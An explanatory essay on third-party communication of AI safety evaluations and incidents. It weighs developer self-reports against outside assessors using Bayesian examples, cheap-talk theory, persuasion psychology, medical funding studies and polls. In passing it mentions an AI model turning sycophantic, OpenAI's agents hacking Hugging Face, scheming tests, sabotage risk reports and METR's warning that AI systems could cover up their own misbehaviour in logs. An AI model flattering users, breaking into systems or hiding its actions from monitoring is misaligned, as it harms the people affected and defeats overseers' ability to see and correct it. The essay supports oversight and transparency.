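# Third-party communication of AI safety incidents and evaluation results

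## Why developers' own safety reports are doubted

Most of what the public knows about the dangers of advanced AI comes from the companies that build it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train the most capable ("frontier") models, test them before release and monitor them in use. They are therefore usually the first to learn that a model can help with a cyberattack or has done something they did not intend, and they decide how much of this to make public. A safety disclosure is any public statement about a model's dangers, failures or test results. How a disclosure reads can affect the developer's sales, its reputation and the rules it must follow, so many researchers and journalists are reluctant to rely on the company's account alone. One proposed remedy is to let an outside body make some of these disclosures.

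### What developers publish, and who writes it

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Developers collect the results in a system card, which they publish with a new model to describe its testing and known risks. The same company normally runs the tests and writes the card. The journalist Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still took place in-house in November 2026.

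Outsiders test some developers' models, but readers often get the developer's summary of what they found. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, surveyed developers about their safety practices, OpenAI named several outside testers and said it reports their findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant". Such summaries can lack detail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, some system cards mentioned outside evaluators only in the abstract, methods were often missing, and some developers did not name the evaluators at all.

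A few of these outside bodies, or assessors, come up repeatedly. METR is a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Redwood Research, another non-profit, studies how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test models, often before release. Both were called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

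A risk report is a longer document in which the writer argues, from evaluations and internal evidence, how serious a danger is. Anthropic has written one on the risk of sabotage by its models, which METR then reviewed, and METR has produced its own Frontier Risk Report. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted against its developer's intent. Developers usually have the greatest advantage over outsiders in this kind of report, because they tend to hold the logs. After its models were involved in incidents during outside cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI itself published the account of what happened, what made it possible and how the company contained it. It had done the same for an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

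### Two opposite suspicions

The more familiar suspicion is that a developer plays down danger to protect its sales and release date. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told the newsletter Transformer that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which the company that wants to ship a model quickly also decides when the model is too risky to ship, and its safety team can come under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early.

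Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Both companies had promised the Biden White House to publish reports for all significant new models. Some people replied that the promise did not require a report on the day of release, in which case Google may have technically kept it. Still, for several weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. This is evidence of delay and omission, which are less serious than misreporting a result.

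Developers have also admitted to leaving things out on some subjects. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people at for-profit and non-profit model developers. One said of environmental costs that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that, given the political climate, bias is "something we downplay". The researchers also scored 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. They rated each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven social impacts, such as bias, privacy and energy use. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64.

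That gap probably overstates the difference in candour. The researchers kept only peer-reviewed papers from their literature search, and a paper written to measure bias will contain more about bias than a release document that has to cover everything. They scored whether details were present, not whether the tests were sound. They also excluded reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute because those deal with dangers such as biological weapons. The interviews are stronger evidence, although ten people talking about social impacts cannot establish how the same companies handle a finding about bioweapons.

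Some people suspect the opposite, that developers exaggerate danger. A warning that a model is dangerously capable may also serve as advertising to customers and investors. Lawmakers who believe the warning may write rules that large companies can afford to follow but small rivals cannot. One person interviewed by Reuel and colleagues wanted governments to work with technical experts who were "not necessarily from companies, to prevent regulatory capture", in which firms control the rules meant to bind them. The question of exaggeration arose with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026, citing its hacking ability. That June, the research group Epoch AI published a review of the evidence titled "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?"

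It is harder to document that a developer has exaggerated a model's dangers than that it has understated them. Anyone can see that a system card is missing or late, but an exaggerated warning can be discovered only if someone else tests the same model. A developer that calls a model too dangerous to release has a reason to keep most people from testing it.

Readers suspect developers of both understating and exaggerating danger, which is worse for a developer than either suspicion alone. If readers knew that companies always understated danger, they could adjust their estimates of it upward. Because developers have incentives to do both, readers do not know which way to adjust, and a developer can lose credibility with an alarming report as easily as with a reassuring one.

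Some of the doubt arises because even an honest team can miss problems that outside testers might catch. OpenAI's tests did not detect that an update to GPT-4o had made the model sycophantic (excessively flattering and agreeable), which Transformer suggests outside experts might have spotted. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to talk themselves out of their own warnings. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, observes in the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (2025) that about a billion people use these systems, in many languages, and that internal testers probably do not speak all of them.

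### Four jobs inside the phrase "third party"

Companies and their critics both call for "third-party" assessment, but they can mean different things by it. Assessment involves producing evidence by running a test or investigating an event, sometimes checking that evidence, writing the public account, and deciding whether to publish it. An outsider can do any one of these jobs while the developer does the rest.

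OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three separate kinds of outside work. In independent evaluations, an outside laboratory applies its own methods to an early version of a model. In methodology reviews, outsiders examine tests that OpenAI has run. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in surveys about it. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of experts devised biological scenarios and scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI then included the exercise in its system cards.

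In the methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, outside assessors checked evidence that OpenAI had produced. To find out whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be highly capable in biology or hacking, OpenAI did the retraining itself. Few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so the assessors spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's methods and results and recommending changes. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others.

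| Arrangement | Produces the evidence | Checks it | Writes the account | Publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house tests in a system card | Developer | No outsider | Developer | Developer |
| Outside laboratory's tests for OpenAI before release | Outside laboratory | OpenAI, for confidentiality and accuracy | OpenAI in summary; sometimes the laboratory in full | OpenAI; the laboratory with OpenAI's approval |
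| Methodology review of gpt-oss | OpenAI | Outside assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| METR's occasional tests of released models without the developer | METR | Nobody by prior agreement | METR | METR |

A company could truthfully call any of the last three "third-party assessment". METR's tests of models already released are the only ones whose results the developer does not influence, and they happen too late to affect the release.

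Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true and "assessment" for any activity that involves evaluation, verification or both. They reserve "audit" for a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give others assurance about them. For a frontier developer, their definition also requires deep access to the company's unpublished information. They wrote that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist by that standard, though they counted a few early examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

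### First, second and third parties

Longpre sorts evaluators by their distance from the developer. First-party evaluators are the company's own staff, who have the deepest access. Second-party evaluators are outsiders the company has let in, such as the UK AI Security Institute or OpenAI's network of red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Third-party evaluators can be anyone, including users, journalists, doctors and well-intentioned hackers. Independence and the number of possible testers increase with distance from the developer, while access decreases. Longpre considers all three groups necessary.

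Other writers define "third party" differently. Reuel and colleagues count any evaluation by someone other than the model's provider as third-party. OpenAI applies the phrase to laboratories that work under contract with it and see its models before release. In Longpre's scheme, these laboratories would be close to the second party. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such evaluations as a source of additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. This description does not specify who writes up the evidence or who may publish it.

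Longpre is mainly concerned with a related problem, which is that users and researchers outside a company who find a flaw in its product have no good way to report it. According to Longpre, they now tend to keep quiet, email a single company, or post on social media before somebody else does. People who find conventional software bugs have legal protection, platforms that pass their reports on, and rewards, of which Google alone paid about $12 million in a year. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), written with specialists in security, law and policy, proposes extending this system to AI through standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and a shared channel for reporting a flaw to every company it affects. The shared channel matters because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

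Flaw disclosure passes information from the public to the developer, whereas incident reports and system cards pass it from the developer to the public, and the developer controls both the evidence and who can see it. A reporting form does little to change that. Outsiders need access to the evidence and the freedom to describe it.

### From verifiable claims to METR's disclaimer

Outside scrutiny is a fairly new idea in AI. By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether any of them followed those principles. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed shifting attention to "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. They compared this to flying, where passengers trust the laws, institutions and technical checks around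 an aircraft manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety.

The report, which grew out of an April 2019 workshop and had lead authors at OpenAI and Cambridge, proposed ten mechanisms for making claims checkable. The first was third-party auditing, and the others ranged from secure computer chips to sharing information about AI incidents. The report argued that developers have good reasons to keep some things secret but can also use those reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. An auditor with privileged access could examine the secret material and tell others whether the developer's claims were accurate.

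The 2020 paper "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" lists four possible arrangements for auditing AI systems: an independent body backed by government sanctions, an audit entirely within government, private expert organisations, or an internal audit after which the company discloses some results. It leaves open who should pay and recommends a task force to study the question. It says only that auditors' results "might be made publicly available". When the paper came out, OpenAI said it would look to adopt several of its ten proposed mechanisms.

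Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further to bring out hidden abilities), and it never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged both limits in its system card and wrote that reliably judging the model's risky capabilities would need further experiments without those limits.

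Some readers mistook METR for an auditor, and METR later published a statement saying it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described the work as an informal pilot or a research collaboration and said it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and no duty to do so. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would affect the decision to release.

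METR had therefore produced evidence, while OpenAI wrote the public account and controlled its release. METR had no reason to play down its own work, so its statement is unusually good evidence of how little an outsider's name in a system card could mean in those years.

Access has improved since, and the argument is now about publication. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company with a right to publish what they found. However, the journalist Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field still had no standard for a rigorous audit. That October, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile been seeking significant control over what such evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did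 not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking for the right to approve the full text of reports.

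## When an outside messenger makes a report more believable

How much a report should change a reader's mind depends on how likely its writer was to make the same report if the facts had been different. If a company would warn of danger whatever its tests found, its warning carries no information. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, formalizes this idea and implies that an outside messenger can make some reports much more believable but hardly affect others.

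### How much a warning is worth

Suppose a reader initially believes there is a 20% chance that a new model has a particular dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The developer profits from alarm, perhaps because a frightening model impresses investors. The developer issues a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 45% of the time if it is not.

Among 1,000 such models, the developer would warn about 180 of the 200 dangerous ones and 360 of the 800 harmless ones. Only 180 of its 540 warnings would be correct, so a reader who hears one should raise the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 33%.

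An outside assessor with nothing to gain also warns 90% of the time if the danger is real, but only 9% of the time if it is not. For the same 1,000 models, it issues 180 correct warnings and 72 false ones. A reader who hears this assessor's warning should raise their estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 20% to 71%.

The developer and the assessor are equally likely to catch a real danger, so the assessor's warning is stronger evidence only because the assessor raises fewer false alarms. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a warning if the danger is real divided by the chance of a warning if it is not. It is 2 for this developer and 10 for this assessor. To update a belief, the reader multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, which become 2 to 4 (33%) after the developer's warning and 10 to 4 (71%) after the assessor's.

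These rates are only illustrative, but the same method shows some limits of using an outsider. An assessor with no stake in the answer can still be bad at finding it. If its tests are so weak that it warns 60% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it is not, its warning raises belief to only 27%, less than the biased developer's warning did on its own. METR's limited access to GPT-4 in 2023 carried this kind of risk.

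It also matters whether the outsider adds evidence. If an assessor repeats the developer's findings under its own name, belief should stay at 33%. If it runs a separate test whose errors are independent of the developer's, the two ratios multiply to 20 and belief rises to 83%. A review of the developer's own experiment, such as the one for gpt-oss, should usually put belief between these figures, because the reviewers can catch errors in the method but still rely on the developer's data.

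Even a very credible outsider may fail to convince someone who thought the danger was far-fetched. A reader who initially put the probability of danger at 2% rather than 20% should raise it to only 17% after the assessor's warning. Two people can therefore trust the same assessor equally and still disagree about the model.

### Reassurance, and the power to change a finding

Most system cards are largely reassuring because they accompany models that the developer has decided to release. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and an assessor is right 90% of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous. It reports "safe" for 20 of the dangerous models and 720 of the harmless ones. A reader who sees "safe" should lower their estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to 2.7%.

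Now suppose that the developer can turn half of all bad findings into clean ones. It might edit the conclusions, narrow the test to exclude the problem, or press the assessor to soften its wording. The assessor still finds 180 of the 200 dangerous models, but 90 of those findings are reported as clean. Together with the 20 dangerous models it missed, that makes 110 clean reports on dangerous models. Of its 80 false alarms about harmless models, 40 are also reported as clean, which brings the number of clean reports on harmless models to 760. A "safe" report from the same assessor now lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only to 12.6%, more than four times the earlier figure.

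Warnings that survive the developer's interference are as reliable as before. Without interference, 180 of the assessor's 260 warnings are correct, and with it, 90 of 130 are, which is 69% in both cases. A developer with editorial control therefore weakens clean reports, the ones it would most like people to believe. This happens only if readers know about the control. Readers who don't will still take a clean report to mean a 2.7% chance of danger, so the terms of an assessment matter to them as well as its result.

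The calculation assumes that the developer overturns correct and incorrect findings equally often. Developers can fairly reply that they know their systems best and can spot an outsider's mistakes. If the developer used its influence only to remove half of the false alarms, the chance of danger after a clean report would be 2.6%, slightly lower than with no influence, and the chance after a warning would be 82% instead of 69%. A right to correct factual errors can therefore make a report more accurate. But a reader who sees only the final version cannot tell whether the developer corrected an error or removed a true finding.

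Payment can also change these rates. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them. Economists who model certifiers find that a certifier can sometimes profit by revealing little.

### When the developer needs no help

A developer that loses money and reputation from bad news has little reason to invent any. Suppose it admits a danger 30% of the time when the danger is real and 1% of the time when it is not. Although this developer hides most real dangers, its admission should raise the reader's estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to 88%, a larger increase than the outside assessor's warning justified. Its reassurance should lower the estimate only from 20% to 15%. An assessor could therefore add a lot to this developer's reassurances but not much to its admissions.

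The table extends the example to both kinds of report. It assumes that each source always gives either a warning or a reassurance, and that the reader starts at 20%.

| Source | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Belief in danger after a warning | Belief in danger after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that profits from alarm | 90% | 45% | 33% | 4% |
| Developer that loses by alarm | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |
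| Developer that is equally likely to be either | 60% | 23% | 39% | 11% |
| Assessor with no stake and good tests | 90% | 9% | 71% | 3% |
| Assessor with no stake and weak tests | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| Assessor that is right 90% of the time, but the developer turns half its bad findings clean | 45% | 5% | 69% | 13% |

In the third row, the reader does not know whether the developer gains or loses by alarming people. Many readers of AI companies' reports are in this position. A company's painful and truthful admission then raises belief only to 39%, compared with 88% if readers were sure of its motives. In this case, an outsider can help even with bad news.

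Whether an admission is against a company's interest also depends on what it admits. A company that says its model is extremely good at hacking may attract customers as well as regulators, but admitting that it failed to notice what its model was doing for several days is less likely to attract customers. Some reports contain both kinds of statement, and a reader could reasonably believe the account of the failure while wanting someone outside the company to measure the capability.

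### Why biased sources tend to be vague

The arithmetic so far has taken each source's honesty as given. Economists have also asked what a self-interested source would choose to say when it knows its audience understands its motives. They call a message "cheap talk" when sending it does not in itself leave the source worse off and nobody can check it.

In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender in effect divides the possible truths into bands and reveals only which band the truth lies in.

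Suppose, for example, that a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants its response to match the danger exactly. The developer wants the response to be 0.1 higher than the danger, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its smaller rivals. If the regulator believed the developer's figures, the developer would report 0.4 for a model at 0.3. The regulator would expect this and adjust, the developer would expect the adjustment and exaggerate further, and precise figures would soon mean nothing.

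A coarse report can still be believable. Suppose the developer says "low" if its model is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The regulator responds at 0.15, the middle of the lower band, when it hears "low", and at 0.65, the middle of the upper band, when it hears "high". A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. A developer below 0.3 does better by saying "low" and one above 0.3 does better by saying "high", so neither has a reason to lie. But the regulator learns very little from "high", which covers everything from 0.3 to 1.

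If the developer wanted the response to be 0.25 or more above the truth, the regulator could learn nothing from the developer's messages. With a gap of only 0.01, the developer could credibly distinguish up to seven bands. An outside messenger whose aims are closer to the regulator's can therefore communicate more detail, even if it knows no more than the developer.

*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes two extremes. If sender and receiver want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one gains exactly what the other loses, neither does better than if the message were meaningless. AI developers and regulators usually fall between these extremes, since even a company that wants lenient rules does not want its model to cause a disaster.

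The model depends on several assumptions that only partly fit AI companies. It assumes that the receiver knows which way the sender leans and by how much, but readers of safety reports often disagree about that. It also assumes that lying has no consequences for the sender, but AI companies can face lawsuits, leaks and angry employees if they publish something false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end, a sender may withhold information but cannot lie about it. An outside assessor can move a developer's claim towards that end by checking it, even if the developer still writes the report.

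### What readers can infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied senders who can withhold information but cannot lie. They found that, under certain conditions, these senders gain nothing by keeping quiet, because the audience assumes the worst.

Suppose five developers have sound test results that put the chance of danger at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If all five stay silent, readers assume the average, 30%, for each. The developers at 10% and 20% look safer if they reveal their results, so they publish. Readers now know that the silent developers average 40%, which gives the one at 30% a reason to publish. The remaining two average 45%, so the one at 40% publishes as well. Only the developer at 50% is left, and readers can infer its result even if it stays silent.

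Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. A wary buyer should wonder which other comparisons the salesman chose not to show.

This reasoning holds only if readers know the developer has a result. Otherwise, silence might mean only that nobody ran the test. If the reasoning always held, developers would publish everything except the very worst results, readers would recognise those from the developer's silence, and the public would hardly need outside messengers to announce bad results.

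Suppose again that the reader starts at 20%, and that the developer has a perfect test, publishes clean results and hides bad ones. If the reader is certain that the developer ran the test, silence proves the danger. If the reader thinks there was a 90% chance of a test, silence raises belief to 71%, as much as the good assessor's explicit warning did. At a 50% chance, silence raises belief to 33%. At 10%, it raises belief only to 22%, and the developer can hide the result with almost no damage to its reputation.

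Readers were in roughly this position in the weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. An outsider could have helped them without publishing any results, by announcing that an assessment had begun and on what date. Readers could then have learned something from a later silence. The same reasoning applies to incidents. The public often does not know that an incident has happened, so it has no reason to be suspicious when no report appears.

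Silence can also have an innocent explanation. A developer may withhold the details of a hacking test because publishing them would help attackers. Testing and reporting cost money, and a small company may skip both. A company may keep quiet about a harmless fact because a customer or regulator could use it as leverage in negotiations. Outsiders may therefore mistake a company that is hiding a bad result for one with a better reason, unless someone who has seen the material can confirm that the reason is genuine.

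### How people judge a biased speaker

Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to a speaker's motives. In an experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978), participants with no firm opinion read about a small town whose main industry threatened to pollute a river. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of protecting the environment. Some participants learned about the lawyer's past ties, which were either to industry or to environmental groups. Others learned about the audience, which was either company workers or people who wanted a clean river.

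The speech was more persuasive when the speaker's background or audience would have led participants to expect the opposite view. Participants seem to have reasoned that the speech was probably based on the facts, since neither loyalty nor flattery explained it.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) explains that the experiment separated two kinds of bias. A speaker with a "knowledge bias" has a distorted view of the facts, and one with a "reporting bias" knows the facts but is unwilling to state them. Participants considered a lawyer with environmentalist ties sincere, but less persuasive than a lawyer with industry ties who took the same position.

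The distinction also applies to AI. A company's safety team may honestly believe that its model is safe, but readers may still doubt that judgement because the team has spent months among people who want to release the model. Outside assessors can have a knowledge bias too. Many people join AI safety organisations because they already worry about AI, so readers may discount their warnings somewhat and find their reassurances especially convincing.

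In a follow-up, Wood had 288 female psychology students read an interview with a fellow student who argued against the reader's own view on restricting pornography on campus. Some had first read that he strongly supported or opposed unlimited free speech. Readers rated him less biased and more objective when his argument went against his earlier position, which is reasonable evidence about who seems biased. The experiment is poor evidence about who persuades, because the effect on readers' opinions was only marginal and Wood reports it in opposite directions in the results section and the discussion.

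Wood's participants also remembered fewer of the arguments when the speaker took an unexpected side. Wood attributes this to participants paying less attention to what he said once they had decided he was unbiased. If people read AI reports this way, a respected outside name could make them less likely to notice a weak test. An earlier experiment on topics that mattered more to the participants found the reverse, so a regulator with a decision to make might read more closely than a casual reader.

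A source's influence may not last. Hovland and Weiss (1951) compared the opinions people formed from high- and low-credibility sources. According to a summary by the textbook publisher Macmillan, readers at first agreed more with the expert author, but four weeks later the source no longer made a difference. One explanation is that people remember a claim after they have forgotten who made it. An outside messenger may therefore matter more for a decision due this week, such as whether to buy or block a new model, than for what the public comes to believe over a year.

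### What doctors do with industry-funded trials

Medicine is a closer comparison, because drug companies also pay for the studies that decide whether their products sell. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of invented drug trials to specialists in internal medicine, and 269 (53.5%) responded. Each doctor read about three made-up drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and which funder the summary named: a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health, or none.

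The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but at each level of rigour they rated company-funded trials lower, so a company could not avoid the discount by running a better trial. Compared with summaries that mentioned no funder, the odds of a more favourable answer were 0.63 times as high for how rigorous the trial seemed, 0.71 times for confidence in its results, and 0.68 times for willingness to prescribe the drug. This is a moderate discount, since a factor of 0.68 would reduce an even chance of prescribing to about 40%.

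The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* argues that the discount may be rational, because a summary cannot show whether a company withheld data, left other trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter, and companies have done all three. It also warns that a list of scandals does not show how much more common such practices are in industry trials, so nobody knows how large the discount should be.

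The study may overstate how strongly doctors react to funding disclosures in ordinary practice. According to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary from NEJM, which published the study, the participants knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying the effect of these disclosures. People who know they are in a study of bias may be unusually alert to it.

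In two later experiments, researchers concealed the purpose from participants and found much smaller effects. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues gave each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real industry-funded trials with favourable conclusions. A third of the doctors saw no mention of funding, a third saw the company's name, and a third saw both the name and the trial authors' financial ties to the company.

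Naming the funder raised the doctors' confidence by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 1.0). Also disclosing the authors' financial ties lowered confidence by 0.4 points compared with no disclosure (−1.3 to 0.4). The researchers had recruited only enough doctors to detect a large effect, so their results make a large loss of confidence unlikely but don't rule out a modest one.

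Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, surveyed 395 Dutch psychiatrists about an invented antipsychotic drug. Each saw one of four summaries, in which the drug did well or badly and the authors did or did not disclose company funding. On a 10-point scale, average credibility was 4.64 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial's result mattered more, with the unfavourable version averaging 5.10 and the favourable version 4.29.

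Tijdink and colleagues found that bad news about a drug gained about the same credibility with psychiatrists whether or not a company had paid for the trial. If admissions against interest are more believable, the bad news should have gained more credibility when the company paid. When asked directly, the same psychiatrists rated their agreement that a drug company can influence study results at 8.0 out of 10, but they apparently did not apply this general suspicion to the summary they read.

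The studies may have reached different results because some drew more attention to the funder than others. The doctors in Kesselheim's study compared several summaries and knew what the study was about, while the French and Dutch doctors each read one summary and didn't know what was being studied. News coverage of AI companies is probably closer to Kesselheim's study, because journalists often discuss the motives behind a safety announcement in the same article that reports it. Reading a system card directly may be closer to the French and Dutch studies. If so, an outside messenger would make more difference to people who read the news coverage than to people who read the system card.

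### Revealing one's own bad news

Other research appears to favour having the developer make the report itself. Lawyers sometimes reveal damaging evidence about their own client before the other side can, which psychologists call "stealing thunder". In mock trials, this made defendants seem more credible and a guilty verdict less likely than when the prosecution revealed the same evidence.

Companies can gain similarly from disclosing bad news themselves. *Softening the Blow (2014)* compared consumers' reactions to negative information disclosed by the company itself and by a third party. Self-disclosure considerably reduced the damage to companies without a good reputation, apparently because it made them seem more trustworthy. It made no difference for companies that already had a good reputation. AI companies are unlikely to benefit much from a good reputation at present, so they may have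 the most to gain from disclosing bad news first.

In these studies, stealing thunder succeeds when people think better of the company, or react less strongly, than they would have if someone else had broken the news. The studies don't measure whether readers end up with accurate beliefs. A developer's own account of an AI incident could therefore succeed by making the public treat a serious failure as a minor one, which would protect the company's reputation but leave people less well informed about the danger. When a company admits an incident, it also gains credibility that its description of the severity may not deserve.

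The tactic has limits. *Weathering the crisis (2016)* found that it worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western settings and concluded that it may not work equally well everywhere, though six pairs are too few to show where it fails. A frontier developer publishes for readers in many countries, and many of them already suspect that its announcements are publicity.

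### Whom the public trusts about AI

Americans' trust in AI companies is low. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on 30 September, found that 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults the same month, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

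CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a poll that asked 2,064 adults why companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace workers. Smaller majorities thought they also wanted to advance science and medicine.

Independent testing is popular. In 2025 Gallup found that 72% of Americans thought independent experts should conduct safety tests, while only 16% would let each company make its own rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026 and found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The same share supported making companies publish their own safety results. Most people evidently want to hear from both independent reviewers and companies, but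 the poll did not cover whom they would believe if the two disagreed.

People would not automatically extend this goodwill to a government body. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54% worldwide and 81% in Singapore. Fewer than half of US adults trust information from government agencies at all, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). The same report from an official institute might therefore reassure readers in Singapore but fail to reassure many Americans. However, people may trust a technical institute and its scientists more than the government that funds it.

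None of these polls tested the same AI finding under different messengers. They measured general trust and support for policies, and the example of the Dutch psychiatrists suggests that general suspicion may not carry over to a particular report. A direct test would take one finding about a model and randomly attribute it to the developer, a non-profit assessor or a government institute. Some participants would need to see an alarming version and others a reassuring one, since people who disbelieve a company when it reassures them may believe it when it admits a fault. Participants would estimate the chance of danger before reading, just after reading and again a month later, because Hovland and Weiss's readers had stopped distinguishing between the expert and everyone else by then.

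## Deciding what the developer says itself

Readers may believe a company's admission that something went wrong but doubt its judgement of how serious it was, so it makes sense to decide separately who should deliver each. A disclosure can contain an urgent warning to the people affected, the bare facts, the root cause, a judgement of severity, the remedies, test scores and an overall conclusion about risk. Who should deliver each part depends on who knows most about it, who would gain by distorting it, how soon people need it and who should answer for mistakes.

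### Warnings, facts and causes

If a model has broken into another company's computers, that company needs to know within hours. The developer should send the warning itself, because it has the logs and can act before an assessor has even signed a confidentiality agreement. It should do this even when it is unsure, though a false alarm would be embarrassing. For example, if the developer is only 30% sure that its model copied a customer's passwords, it should still warn the customer, because changing the passwords would take an afternoon and dealing with a break-in could take months. The developer should also be held accountable for any delay. If it sends an assessor a copy of the warning at the same time, the assessor can later report how long the developer took.

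The developer usually knows the most about which model did what, when and to whom, although the victim may have its own logs. The developer should publish these facts within days and openly correct any that turn out to be wrong. The main way it could distort the account is by leaving things out, so an assessor should later compare the account with the raw logs. Even an honest developer's logs may have gaps. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect the tools that record models' actions as carefully as they protect other critical security systems.

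The developer's engineers also know most about the root cause, but they have more freedom to choose a flattering explanation. They could blame a misconfigured test environment, which sounds quick to fix, rather than say that training rewarded the behaviour, which would cast doubt on the company's other models.

Outsiders can struggle to establish a cause alone. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. A small outside team is therefore a poor substitute for the developer's engineers, but it can test their explanation. The developer should publish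 its explanation and the supporting evidence, and the assessor should publish which other explanations it could and could not rule out.

### Severity, remedies and test scores

Once the developer and an assessor agree on the facts, judging severity takes less inside knowledge. The developer also benefits from a mild rating, and research on "stealing thunder" (disclosing one's own bad news before others do) suggests that readers may trust that rating too much if the developer discloses the problem first. The case for handing part of the message to an assessor is therefore strongest for the severity rating.

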